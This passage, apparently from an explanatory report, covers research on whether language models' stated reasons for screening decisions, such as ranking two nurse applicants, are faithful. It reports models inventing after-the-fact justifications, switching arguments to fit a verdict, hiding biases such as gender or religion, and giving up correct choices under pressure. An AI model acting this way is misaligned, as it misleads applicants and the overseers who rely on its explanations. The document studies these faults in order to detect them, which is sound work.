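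In the nurse example, the equivalent is the claim that Nurse A has only two years in intensive care, which anyone with the file can see is false.

Switched arguments are harder to catch because every statement may be true. When asked whether Carson City is north of Cape May County, DeepSeek R1 answered "no" because the county's northernmost point is further north than the city. When asked whether the county is north of the city, it used the county's main latitude instead and again answered "no", this time correctly. A screening model could do the same with experience. It might count only Nurse A's years in a large hospital, find two, and reject the application, then count all four of Nurse B's years regardless of where the nurse had worked.

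A tester could also ask the model in one prompt whether Nurse A is better qualified than Nurse B, and in another whether Nurse B is better qualified than Nurse A. Nurse A is better qualified, so the correct answers are "yes" and "no". If the model answered "no" to both, the tester could compare the two sets of reasons. Both prompts would contain both files, though, so the result would apply to side-by-side comparison and might not apply to the calls that produced the original verdicts.

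### Bent reasons or faulty recall

Arcuschin and colleagues also consider the rival explanation that changes in wording affect which facts a model recalls. If so, the model's reasoning is mistaken but could still be faithful.

The researchers reply that models often give the correct value in one direction and an incorrect one in the other, which looks like choosing facts to suit an answer. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers chose pairs where the model tended to give the same answer twice. Any fact that changed between the two questions was therefore likely to support that answer.

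The better evidence comes from pairs in which the model switched arguments without changing any facts, because faulty recall can't explain them. Among the eight models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, the median share of such cases was 18%. In a further 52%, again at the median, the model altered facts without switching arguments, which faulty recall could still explain.

The researchers also trained simple statistical predictors on the internal activity of one model, Llama 3.3 70B, recorded while it read a question and before any reasoning began. On kinds of question the predictors had not seen, the best one accounted for about 67% of the variation in how often the model would answer "yes". The model's lean toward "yes" or "no" was therefore partly present before it wrote anything. However, this was the best result from many layers and positions, and a predictor can pick up information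 that the model does not use.

Sometimes the model did not know the relevant fact. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking, was asked yes-or-no questions about which of two Indian films, *Taal* or *Puratchikkaaran*, came out later. It answered "yes" in 25 of 25 runs when the question was asked in one direction and in 23 of 25 when it was asked in the other. It always dated *Taal* correctly to 1999, but placed *Puratchikkaaran* before or after that year depending on the direction of the question. When asked directly for the date of *Puratchikkaaran* without extended thinking, it replied that it did not know. It admitted uncertainty in 32% of its thinking but never in the answers shown to the user.

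The rate for the same model rose from 0.04% to 0.25% when its thinking allowance increased from 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) to 64,000. With the shorter allowance, the model declined to answer at least once on 27.1% of the questions. With the longer one, that figure was 6.5%, and the model tended to find a reason for "yes" or "no" instead. Explicit permission to answer "N/A" lowered the rate from 7.42% to 4.76% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only from 13.49% to 12.81% for GPT-4o-mini.

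Ambiguous questions could account for much of the unfaithfulness measured in the models with the lowest rates. One of the researchers reread 300 pairs that had passed the filter and judged 2% of them ambiguous, and several models had unfaithful rates well below 2%. Ambiguity can't account for a rate of 13.49%, and it doesn't excuse every case, since a model can exploit it. For example, sources disagree about the area of the Venezuelan city of Mérida, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to cite the smaller figures when asked whether Mérida was the smaller of two cities. It then usually answered "yes" to the reversed question as well.

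Ambiguity matters more in screening applicants than in geography questions, because "experience" has several reasonable meanings and "communication skills" has dozens. Arcuschin and colleagues expect unfaithful reasoning to be harder to detect when several arguments are valid.

### Explaining a choice the model did not make

In the reversed questions, researchers have to infer whether the reasons led to the answer. Wu's false reports, described earlier, avoid this problem because a model that accepts one is explaining a choice it never made. Wu ran the test on 200 pairs of chatbot responses, using a method psychologists call choice blindness.

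Most of the fifteen models rejected nearly all of the false reports, which is better than might be expected of models that will justify anything. However, their own reasons were available to them, so they only had to detect the mismatch.

Without those reasons, DeepSeek-R1 accepted about half of the false reports, even though the letter of its chosen response was still in the conversation. Wu concludes that such models had been matching text rather than monitoring themselves. That conclusion fits some models better than others, because most did not become significantly easier to mislead and one became harder to mislead.

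Another condition replaced the false report with open pressure. Wu correctly stated which response the model had preferred, then called the other one much better and suggested that the model reconsider. Thirteen models accepted this suggestion at a median rate of 91.4%. This figure leaves out two other models because a coding error had mixed false reports into their version of the condition. Most of the thirteen had rejected the false reports, so they could identify their earlier choice but still gave it up under pressure.

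The figure may be so high partly because many of the choices were close. People who judged pairs from the same collection agreed with its existing labels only 56.1% of the time. The nurses are less evenly matched, so a model that rereads the two files should be less likely to accept a false report about them.

Wu also reports that models accepted false reports more often when their first preference was weak. But Wu counted a preference as weak if it disagreed with the human label, which is a poor measure of how firmly the model held it.

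People did the same task with a different kind of deception. Fifty online participants each chose between 20 pairs of responses. On four of the pairs, the next page showed the response they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and they had to justify it. They failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then saw a muddled response that called Lucifer a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

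That participant was less typical than the 91% suggests. Only 42 of the 200 justifications drew on the response that Wu had swapped in. Another 69 drew on the response the participant had actually chosen, 71 were too vague to trace, and in 18 the participant reported the swap. Some participants who had not objected described the trick afterwards, so not everyone who stayed silent had been fooled.

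The human and model figures are not comparable because people saw one response and no reminder of their choice, while the models had both responses and their own first answer in the conversation. A closer equivalent of the human test would delete the model's first answer, insert the opposite verdict as its own, and ask for its reasons. This matters for screening because the follow-up probe runs in a new prompt, where the model has only the questioner's account of what it decided.

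### Reconciling conflicting statements on request

Once a model has acknowledged rejecting Nurse A and advancing Nurse B, its justification has to make the two verdicts compatible. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2026) measured how well models reconcile statements that seem to conflict when instructed to do so. In its opening example, a woman hates coffee but buys it every day, and the explanation is that her job includes fetching coffee for her colleagues.

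The researchers started from 275 pairs of statements that people had most often labelled contradictory, though never unanimously. A model received the first statement *p* and the second statement *h* and wrote an explanation *e*. A second model, Gemma 4 31B, judged whether the explanation was effective, meaning that someone who read *p* and *e* together would conclude that *h* was probably true, and coherent, meaning that *e* did not contradict *p*. The scores cover the 195 pairs that the judge had considered contradictory at the start.

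Even the best of the thirteen models, GPT-5.6 Sol, satisfied both rules in only about 63% of cases. The small model Qwen3.5 0.8B did so in only 11% without a thinking stage. Coherence was easier than effectiveness. Most models avoided contradicting the first statement in more than 75% of cases, while effectiveness ranged from 18% to 79% across models.

Longer reasoning did not seem to help a given model. After controlling for the model and for how contradictory people had found the pair, a reply twice as long had 44% lower odds of success. Long reasoning may cause mistakes, but models may also reason longer about pairs that are difficult in ways the human labels don't capture. The judge was also imperfect. Two of the researchers checked 104 explanations and agreed with each other only moderately, and the judge agreed with each of them about as often.

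These success rates probably understate how easily a model could defend a bad ranking, because a defence doesn't have to pass such a strict test. If *p* is "The hospital rejected Nurse A, who has six years in intensive care" and *h* is "It advanced Nurse B, who has four", the explanation "The post is in a children's unit, and only Nurse B has worked in one" satisfies both rules. "Nurse B seems a better fit for the team" may fail the rule on effectiveness because it hardly makes the outcome likely, but a busy recruiter might accept it.

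Neither rule requires the explanation to be true. Chan and colleagues intend it as a hypothesis to check afterwards, which is what a person who asked for one would want. They also told the models that a contradiction existed and asked for a plausible way to resolve it. Success at that task does not show that a model will invent a reason when a neutral question leaves it free to admit a mistake. The question "What could explain this difference?" is close to their instruction, and is more likely to get an invented criterion than a question that gives the model the option of changing its verdict.

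### Training that rewards the verdict

Some models may distort their reasons because training taught them what to choose but not to follow criteria they are given later. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) deliberately created this conflict in Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In four separate runs, they rewarded the model for choosing safe options, risky options, immediate rewards or delayed rewards. In a fifth, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. They then gave each trained model written principles that required the opposite behaviour.

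As training went on, the models followed the principles less and reinterpreted them more. In one example, the choice was between a garden that might contain hidden treasures and a bamboo grove certain to contain several useful items. The principles were to seek the highest payoff and accept risk. A model trained to be cautious chose the grove and justified this under the payoff principle by calling the certainty of finding something the highest reward.

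The order of the reasoning also mattered here. In the four tasks about risk and delay, the prompt asked the model which answer it believed was right before having it work through the principles. This produced more reasoning distorted to fit a verdict than working through the principles alone, although both approaches produced some.

Something similar could happen in hiring. Suppose an employer trains a model on its past decisions, which favoured nurses from one hospital, and later gives it written criteria that mention only experience and certificates. The model might go on favouring nurses from that hospital and describe Nurse B's four years as "more focused" than Nurse A's six. (This is an invented case; Howe and Carroll did not test job applications.)

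Their experiment shows that such training can distort reasoning in one small model when the conflict is made deliberately sharp. It does not show that commercial screening models were trained this way, and training of this kind can't be the whole cause. Arcuschin and colleagues found unfaithful pairs in 3.25% of cases for Llama 3.1 70B before it had any training as an assistant, compared with 2.09% for Llama 3.3 70B, which had that training. This comparison isn't entirely clean, because Llama 3.1 worked from five sample answers written by Llama 3.3.

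Howe and Carroll also tested whether another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, could detect motivated reasoning by having it rate each piece from fully genuine to fully motivated. Its ratings reflected the overall rise in motivated reasoning, but it was hard to calibrate. With one version of its instructions it missed 20% of the cases, and with the final version it apparently flagged many honest answers. In a small number of cases, it accepted an answer that plainly broke the principles after reading the reasoning, but marked the same answer wrong when shown it without the reasoning. A recruiter could likewise compare the verdict with the written criteria before reading the rationale.

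### Writing down the evidence first

If models distort their reasons most easily after reaching a verdict, asking for the evidence first should help. *Faithful or Fabricated?* tested this on five small open models that chose between two summaries of a document. Under one method, the model first wrote notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each summary, with supporting passages. It then had to score and rank the summaries using only those notes, which it could not change. As mentioned earlier, this method made revisions much rarer after the researchers revealed the true labels.

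The drop is partly due to ties. When shown swapped labels, the models using this method declared a tie in 82% to 92% of cases, so there were few winners to overturn. The summaries were often equally good, which made a tie a reasonable answer, but these results don't show how the method would perform on applicants who clearly differ.

The study gives only indirect evidence about how explanations change when a verdict does. After revealing the true labels, the researchers counted changed verdicts but did not compare the old and new explanations. They compared explanations only where the labels changed and the verdict stayed the same. They define the distance between two explanations as (1 − *s*)/2, where *s* measures their similarity in meaning from −1 to 1. A reported distance of 0.75 therefore implies a similarity of −0.5, which is surprisingly low for two explanations of the same verdict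 on the same texts.

A test with padded summaries gives more direct evidence of fitted reasons. The researchers added redundant sentences to one summary and used an automatic measure to find explanations whose wording favoured the longer text, for example by treating length as detail. When the models gave an immediate verdict, 30% to 55% of their explanations did this. Telling them to reason through the four criteria raised the share to between 48% and 70%. When they wrote notes first, the share was 15% to 26%. A list of criteria alone therefore did not prevent the problem, and may have given the models more places to put a favourable reason.

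Notes made before the model reached a verdict would record six years of intensive-care experience for Nurse A and four for Nurse B, so citing Nurse A's "limited intensive-care experience" would look odd. Scoring the nurses separately gives weaker protection against such a reason, because the notes on Nurse A would not mention Nurse B and the model could still decide that six years was too few.

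## Experiments that edit the input to test the stated reason

If the model rejected Nurse A for "limited intensive-care experience", then adding years of intensive-care work to Nurse A's application should change the decision. A tester can edit a copy of the application and repeat the comparison, without relying on the model's explanation of its decision. The same method works for a reason the model first gave in reply to the follow-up probe.

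Researchers distinguish necessary factors from sufficient ones. A factor is necessary if changing it alone changes the verdict, and sufficient if the verdict stays the same when all other changeable information is removed. Sufficiency is awkward to test in screening, because a model would reject a file with no nursing licence whatever else it contained. Most of the useful tests therefore change only one thing.

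### Supplying the missing fact

Rastogi ran such a test on small open models. The candidates were mostly films and people from a question-answering dataset, not job applicants. A model chose among four or six candidates, each with a short profile, then identified one it had ruled out and what that profile lacked. Rastogi added a sentence stating the missing fact and asked the original question again in a new prompt.

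In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to pick which of two films had the director who died later. It chose *Nootrukku Nooru*, and its stated reason for ruling out *The Hole in the Wall* was that the film's profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a false statement to that profile that the director had died in 2010. A false statement could still test the stated reason, which was only that the information was missing. The model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new statement.

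Adding any sentence might change a model's choice, so Rastogi also tried an irrelevant sentence of about the same length in the same profile. Rastogi then added both sentences to the profile of a third candidate that the model had not mentioned. In the film example, the choice changed only when the missing fact was added to the rejected film's profile.

The table compares these edits in pairs. The first number is the number of questions in which the model chose the edited candidate under the first edit but not the second, and the second number is the reverse. Their ratio, the odds ratio, is in brackets. A dagger marks differences that were still statistically significant after correcting for twelve comparisons.

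| Edits compared | Three models, four candidates | Three other models, four candidates | First three models, six candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, rejected candidate | 25 to 7 (3.57)† | 10 to 6 (1.67) | 32 to 15 (2.13) |
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, unmentioned candidate | 17 to 6 (2.83) | 13 to 4 (3.25) | 22 to 5 (4.40)† |
| Missing fact, rejected or unmentioned candidate | 34 to 18 (1.89) | 15 to 18 (0.83) | 51 to 25 (2.04)† |
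| Irrelevant sentence, rejected or unmentioned candidate | 19 to 9 (2.11) | 11 to 9 (1.22) | 36 to 9 (4.00)† |

The odds ratio of 3.57 is the best evidence that the stated reasons mattered. It remained significant whichever of the three models Rastogi left out, although its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.54 to 8.26. The effect is also small in absolute terms: adding the missing fact led the models to choose the rejected candidate in 18 more questions than adding an irrelevant sentence did, out of about 380, or roughly 5%. This small effect counts less against the stated reasons because Rastogi left out every case in which the rejected candidate was the correct answer. For example, the model had a good reason to keep rejecting *The Hole in the Wall*, which was not one of the two films in the question.

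The result did not replicate with three other models, or with six candidates. All six comparisons between the missing fact and the irrelevant sentence went in the same direction, which is consistent with a weak effect that the experiment was too small to establish. But the two kinds of sentence also differed in how naturally they read. In the third of questions where they were closest in naturalness, the ratio fell from 3.57 to 2.00 and was no longer significant.

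With six candidates, adding an irrelevant sentence to a profile led the model to choose that candidate far more often if it had named the candidate as rejected than if it had not mentioned them. This is the strongest result, and it does not depend on the model's reasons. A model asked which candidate it ruled out may tend to name its second choice, and a small change is enough to move a second choice into first place. Rastogi could not confirm this explanation, and the effect of placement was reversed when the experiment measured the probability of each answer instead of the written choice. In the nurse example, any added sentence might help a borderline applicant, so the tester should compare Nurse A's edited file with a version that contains an irrelevant sentence, as well as with the original.

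Some stated reasons can be shown to be false without editing the input. About 32% of the specific rejections listed something as missing that the profile contained. A screening model would make the same error if it rejected Nurse A for having no specialist certificate when the file includes one, and a recruiter could catch it by reading the file.

Rastogi's program for reading the models' answers also made an error that other testers could easily repeat. In 17.1% of the responses that could be checked, it recorded a rejected candidate as the chosen one because the model had gone on to discuss that candidate. If the error had not been corrected, six comparisons would have passed the significance test instead of four.

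### How well models pick their most important reasons

Models usually give several reasons, and a tester can edit the part of the input each one cites, one at a time. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues did this in *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) with newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. In one task, a model read an invented client's profile with 18 features, recommended one of 13 financial advisers and named the three features that had influenced it most.

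The researchers then replaced each feature with a very different value. Changing the feature that the model had named first altered the recommendation 73% of the time, compared with 58% for the second and 48% for the third. Changing the most influential feature that the model had not named altered it 70% of the time. In 57.6% of recommendations, at least one unnamed feature had more effect than the weakest named one.

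That comparison is a demanding test because it compares the most influential of the 15 unnamed features with the least influential of the three named ones. A model that named three of the 18 features at random would find the top three about once in 816 attempts, ignoring ties. The models did much better than that, but a reader who assumed the three named features mattered most would usually be wrong.

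The size of the edit also affects the result. In a second task, models rated the risk of prompts containing several dangerous passages. Replacing the passage a model had named first changed the rating 71% of the time when the replacement came from a contrasting category, and 31% of the time when it was of the same kind. So raising Nurse A's experience from six years to seven may not change the ranking even if the model takes experience into account, and raising it to twelve would be a better test.

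### Factors that the reasons leave out

When a model states a reason for its ranking, a tester knows what to edit in the application. A factor the model doesn't mention is harder to find, because someone has to think of it first. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a language model read 30 of the applications in each task, without any verdicts, and suggest factors that might affect the verdicts. The same language model then wrote two versions of each application, one with the suggested factor and one without it.

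Seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged 1,336 résumés for a software engineering job, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications, each with and without a given factor. If *a* is the number of applicants a model accepted only with the factor present, and *b* the number it accepted only with the factor absent, the factor's effect is (*a* − *b*)/*N*, where *N* is the total number of applicants. The researchers reported the factor as an unmentioned influence if *a* and *b* differed by more than chance would explain and the model cited the factor in at most 30% of its responses to the applications where the verdict changed. Dismissing a factor as irrelevant counted as citing it.

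In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured applicants with names or affiliations associated with Black people, without giving either as a reason. One model, QwQ-32B, favoured Spanish-speaking applicants, although the job description did not ask for Spanish. These effects were about 3 to 5 percentage points. The researchers regard them as lower bounds because their statistical tests were strict.

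Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. The debt-to-income ratio was the same in both, but the model treated it as an insurmountable problem in the rejection and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval. It did not mention religion among its reasons. As with the switched arguments in the reversed geography questions, each explanation looks reasonable on its own, and a reader would notice the inconsistency only by comparing the two.

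Each version received only one response, so a single pair like this could differ by chance. The evidence that religion mattered comes from all 2,500 applications, where Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 92 extra approvals. The model cited religion in 12.4% of its responses to the pairs whose verdicts changed.

The method can miss biases. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour certain applicants and hide it, the test caught 85% of these planted biases. The test also cannot find a factor that nobody proposes. A factor that the model doesn't mention may also be legitimate. Formal writing raised approval rates for loans in two models, and some employers would say that clear writing is a qualification.

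Models differ in how much they disclose. For one factor related to race, GPT-4.1 mentioned it in 6% of its ordinary responses and Grok 4.1 Fast in 67.5%. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, found that disclosure can also vary by task within a single model. They labelled one of two texts as new and the other as old, then swapped the labels. On factual answers, Qwen3 235B's preference moved by 32 percentage points and its reasons mentioned the labels 57% of the time. On creative writing the shift was nearly as large, at 29 points, but the reasons mentioned the labels only 5% of the time. (All six judges in that study are now old.)

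An effect of 4 percentage points rarely changes the outcome for an individual applicant. But the follow-up probe uses pairs chosen because the verdicts looked wrong, and a hidden factor could well be more common in those pairs than among applicants in general.

### Explanations still help predict behaviour

Despite these findings, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* gives evidence that a model's reasons have some value. It covers 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of similar cases from data on health, income, employee turnover and other subjects. In the turnover data, a model predicted from an employee's profile whether that person would soon leave. A second model then predicted the first model's answer for another real employee whose profile differed in one or two features, both with and without the first model's explanation.

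The measure is the share of avoidable mistakes that the explanation removes:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

In an invented example, if the second model is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the result is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The real results ranged from 11% to 37%, and every model's explanations helped on average. Accuracy rose by about 4 to 11 percentage points.

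The researchers also replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another company or family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation scored 1.7 to 4.3 points higher on this measure in all five families, which suggests some self-knowledge. But the borrowed explanations provided roughly 90% of the benefit, so most of the predictive value came from reasons that another capable model could have supplied.

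For 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, all five of the models used as predictors made wrong predictions. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing the principle of not intervening. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved into the men.

This evidence is compatible with hidden factors affecting hiring verdicts. If an unmentioned factor changes 4 verdicts in 100, an explanation that omits it can still predict most of the other 96.

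### True reasons that would not help the applicant

A true reason can still mislead a rejected applicant about what to do next. Arunkumar V (2026) studied this in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, using written rules whose outcomes a computer could calculate exactly. Language models explained the decisions but did not make them.

In one case, a family applying for public housing in the United States had assets above $100,000 and owned a suitable home. Under the rules, either fact was enough to exclude it. Gemma 4 12B explained that the assets were too high, but if the family reduced them and applied again, it would still be refused because of the home.

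When several independent reasons each lead to a refusal, the applicant can succeed only by changing at least one fact in every one of them. An explanation that names a single reason therefore shows the applicant how to succeed only if each of the others shares a fact with it. In six of the seven sets of rules, when several reasons applied, a single true reason almost never gave the applicant a way to succeed.

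Arunkumar V tested 20 models on refusals that mostly had more than one independent reason. Changing the facts cited by the strongest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, was enough to change the outcome in 92% to 99% of cases, compared with 23% to 70% for open models of 8 to 21 billion parameters. When a refusal had four or more independent reasons, the average for the strongest models fell to 84%. Adding an instruction to list every rule behind the refusal raised this rate by 14 to 61 percentage points in 14 open models.

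Rating the explanations for correctness separated useful ones from useless ones only slightly better than guessing. GPT-6 Luna's correctness ratings placed a useful explanation above a useless one 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its ratings of whether acting on the explanation would work did so 97% of the time.

Concrete advice did even worse. Arunkumar V asked three smaller models to say exactly what the applicant should change, then made those changes and ran the rules again. The applicant succeeded in only 17% to 21% of cases. An employer can check advice to Nurse A the same way, by making the suggested change to a copy of the application and screening it again. Models can't offer such advice for reasons the applicant can't change, such as a past career break.

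The supplied-fact test can also miss a real cause when the model has more than one sufficient reason. Suppose either limited experience or a career break would be enough for the model to reject Nurse A. If the tester adds years of experience, the model still rejects her for the career break, even though its rationale named a real cause. An edit that doesn't change the verdict is therefore weak evidence against the stated reason until the tester has also tried it together with other edits.

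### Attempts to bring reasons and verdicts together

The example in which GPT-3.5 preferred whichever nurse was a woman comes from *Walk the Talk?* (2025), in which Matton, Ness and colleagues measured the faithfulness of models' explanations. They estimated how much changing each factor affected a model's answers, then correlated that with how often the model's explanations credited the factor. The correlation is high when the explanations mainly credit the factors that affect the answers. Three older models scored between 0.56 and 0.75 on social questions and between 0.30 and 0.50 on medical exam questions.

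Luo and colleagues tried to raise this correlation by changing the verdict to match the stated reasons. Their method deletes every fact that the explanation did not give as a reason, then asks the model again in a new prompt. On questions with a planted hint, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for one small model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for another. On questions designed to elicit social bias, the gains were smaller and less certain. The method does not address reasons that the model cites but did not use.

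The method could also harm Nurse A if applied without care. Because the rationale mentions only experience, the method would delete her licence, degree and specialist certificate before asking the model again. It is better suited to removing spurious details such as gender than to cases where the rationale lists only some of the relevant qualifications.

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) instead trained two small models to report what influenced their answers. They inserted a phrase into a question and rewarded the model for mentioning it only if it had changed the answer. The correlation between how much a phrase influenced the answer and whether the model mentioned it rose from near zero to as much as 0.66. The improvement carried over to new datasets, but poorly to new kinds of phrase. A model trained on random words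 did not reliably learn to mention a user's opinion that had changed its answer, so such training may not help a model report what affected its ranking of Nurse A.

### Editing a new criterion in and out

Suppose the model answers the follow-up question by saying that Nurse B showed "better communication", and the tester wants to know whether communication itself affected the verdicts.

When asked for specifics, the model cites a line in Nurse B's file about leading weekly meetings with patients' families. The tester moves that line to Nurse A's file. The tester must also remove any other lines in Nurse B's file that show communication skills, or the supposed cause will remain. As a control, the tester also edits each file using an irrelevant line of the same length, such as one about annual fire-safety training.

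Every version goes through the original screening prompt on its own, many times, with no mention of the probe or of communication. The tester should record scores as well as verdicts if the system gives them, since scores were the more sensitive measure for Roy and colleagues. Here are some invented results:

| Version of the application | Advanced, of 50 calls |
|---|---|
| Nurse A, original | 5 |
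| Nurse A, family meetings added | 33 |
| Nurse A, irrelevant line added | 8 |
| Nurse B, original | 46 |
| Nurse B, family meetings removed | 22 |
| Nurse B, irrelevant line removed | 44 |

(Nurse B's original file already contains the fire-safety line in this example.)

Nurse A advanced in 25 more calls with the family meetings added than with the irrelevant line added, a difference of 50 percentage points with a margin of error of about 17. Nurse B advanced in 22 fewer calls with the meetings removed than in the control. The new criterion therefore refers to something that affected the separate verdicts, and the original rationale was incomplete.

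Without the family meetings, Nurse B still advanced in 22 calls and Nurse A in only 5, although Nurse A has more experience and the certificate. The gap between them shrank from 41 calls to 17, so the family meetings leave about 40% of it unexplained.

"Better communication" might also refer to how well the application is written. To check, the tester can polish the prose in Nurse A's application without adding any facts. Chen and Xiao's automatic check for changed evidence, which 505 of their 510 versions passed, can confirm that the facts are the same. If this change alone advances Nurse A, the model was responding to the writing, and the line about family meetings may have helped only because it was well written.

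If neither nurse's results change more than they do under the control edits, the model probably invented the criterion for the comparison. Before concluding this, the tester should check that the results could have changed. A nurse who advances in all 50 calls with or without the line may still have lost points without the verdicts changing.

The same edits can test the original reason. The tester raises Nurse A's intensive-care experience from six years to twelve, once on its own and once with the family meetings added. Cutting it to one year would test whether the model uses experience at all, not whether six years was too few. Suppose twelve years alone raises the number of calls that advance Nurse A from 5 to 7, and twelve years with the family meetings raises it from 33 to 35. More experience then made no clear difference, and "limited intensive-care experience" looks unsound as well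 as incomplete. If the second increase were from 33 to 48, experience would have mattered, but the missing evidence of communication would have hidden its effect.

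## How people justify such choices and how courts treat late reasons

A manager who has already judged an application can't judge an edited version afresh, as a screening model can. Psychologists therefore show different versions of the same choice to different people, and courts compare the rejected person with someone the decision-maker accepted. Both psychologists and courts have long dealt with reasons that people give only when they have to defend a choice.

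### Redefining the job to suit the applicant

In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) asked people to judge an applicant for police chief. Some participants read about a streetwise applicant with few administrative skills, and others read about an educated one with little street experience. The applicant was a man or a woman, depending on the version. Participants rated the applicant's traits, then rated how much each trait matters in a police chief.

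The applicant's gender did not affect how tough or well educated participants thought the applicant was, but it changed what they thought the job required. They gave more importance to whichever credentials a male applicant had, but did not do the same for a woman. A screening model does much the same when it changes how much each credential counts from one nurse to the other.

*Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports similar behaviour in six experiments on hiring and university admissions. Casuistry here means reasoning that sounds principled but is used to justify a conclusion the person already favours. In one experiment, men chose a manager for a construction company from two finalists, a man and a woman, one with more education and the other with more experience. They tended to choose the man whichever advantage he had, and to treat education as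 less important when the woman had more of it.

Each finalist was better than the other on at least one criterion, so people could justify either choice by changing how much weight they gave each criterion. Changing the weights would not be enough to justify choosing Nurse B over the other nurse, and a person would have to add a criterion or misstate a fact.

A reason someone gives late may have occurred to them earlier. *Mixed Motives and Racial Bias* (Norton, Sommers and colleagues, 2006) describes a second set of experiments in which participants' justifications arose while they were evaluating the candidates, not only as strategic additions after the choice. A person who mentions communication skills only when challenged may have been giving them extra weight from the start, for a bad reason.

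### A replication that went the other way

The original police-chief result did not hold up in a much larger experiment. Tierney, Hardy and colleagues (2020), in *Creative destruction in science*, combined materials from the first 2005 experiment with some from a 2007 follow-up. Uhlmann, who co-wrote the 2005 study, was one of the researchers.

Male evaluators slightly favoured the female candidates, by 0.128 standard deviations, and female evaluators showed almost no preference (0.018). Overall, the candidate's gender did not affect which criteria people endorsed, but those who considered themselves especially objective adjusted the criteria in favour of women. The original study had linked the same self-image to favouring men. Of the 194 researchers who forecast the results, 184 predicted that male evaluators would discriminate against women.

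Tierney and colleagues point out that the original samples were small, that the data were more than 15 years old, and that attitudes may have changed. They also found that people who had taken part in similar studies tended to favour women, perhaps to avoid looking sexist. The replication therefore undermines the claim that evaluators generally bend criteria to favour men. It gives some support to the broader idea that people can bend criteria, since one subgroup did so to favour women, but a subgroup result is weaker evidence than an overall effect would be.

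### How often people choose the weaker candidate

These experiments mostly used candidates with different strengths. Barron, Ditlmann and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit and Implicit Belief-Based Gender Discrimination*, also included pairs in which one candidate was better qualified. Eighty people first took quizzes. Another 240 then acted as employers, choosing between two of the quiz-takers based on very short CVs, which gave each candidate's gender and any certificates for scoring in the top 30% on a general-knowledge task or a word search. Employers earned money if they picked the candidate who had done better on a third task, which tested logic.

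When a man and a woman had the same qualifications, employers chose the man 57% of the time. When each had a different certificate, they chose him 58% of the time. But when one candidate had a certificate and the other had none, employers chose the better-qualified candidate about 75% to 85% of the time, with no significant gender bias.

The employers therefore chose the weaker candidate in 15% to 25% of those pairs. GPT-5 did so in about 3% of its comparisons of nurse practitioners, but the two figures are not equivalent because GPT-5 could abstain. The employers had to name someone, although they could then sell the choice for €0.10 and let chance decide. They also had some reason to doubt that a word-search certificate predicted skill at logic. If GPT-4o-mini had to guess instead of abstaining, it would do about as badly as the employers.

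Barron and colleagues estimate that 4% to 8% of the employers favoured women when qualifications were equal and any bias would be obvious, but favoured men when the certificates differed and could serve as an excuse. This group is not visible in the averages, and identifying its members requires comparing several choices by the same employer.

### Settling the criteria beforehand

In their third experiment, Uhlmann and Cohen tested a remedy by having some participants commit to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender. The discrimination disappeared in that group. This is their most useful finding for employers, but the replication did not retest it.

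A study by Charles Ebersole supports the same idea. He asked people to evaluate research comparing home care with day care, some of which assigned children to groups at random and some of which used statistical matching. Tierney and colleagues report that participants tended to reject whichever method produced results that contradicted their beliefs. Participants who had to say which method was more valid before they saw the results did not show this bias. Judging research is a different task from hiring, but in both, people can change their standards once they know whom or what those standards will favour.

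Suppose the hospital writes down, before anyone opens an application, that four years in intensive care is enough, that further years count for a little, and that the certificate counts for more. The rationale "limited intensive-care experience" would then clearly contradict that standard, since Nurse A has six years. If the model later credits Nurse B with teamwork, everyone can see that teamwork was not one of the original criteria.

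A screening model receives the same instructions for every applicant, but a prompt that lists "experience" and "communication" doesn't specify what counts as either or how much weight each gets. Howe and Carroll's trained model nominally followed its written principles while reinterpreting them to fit the answer its training favored. The criteria need to be specific enough to apply without knowing who will benefit.

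A list of criteria fixed in advance can leave out something that matters. If an application reveals a relevant fact that nobody anticipated, the employer can add a criterion and apply it to every applicant, including those already rejected.

### Comparing rejected jurors with accepted ones

American courts often compare paired decisions when lawyers select a jury. Lawyers may use a limited number of peremptory strikes, which remove prospective jurors without a stated reason, but may not strike someone because of race or sex. Offit (2022) describes the three-step test from *Batson v. Kentucky*, a 1986 Supreme Court case. First, the party objecting to a strike shows grounds to suspect discrimination. Second, the lawyer who made the strike offers a neutral explanation. Third, the judge decides whether the strike was discriminatory.

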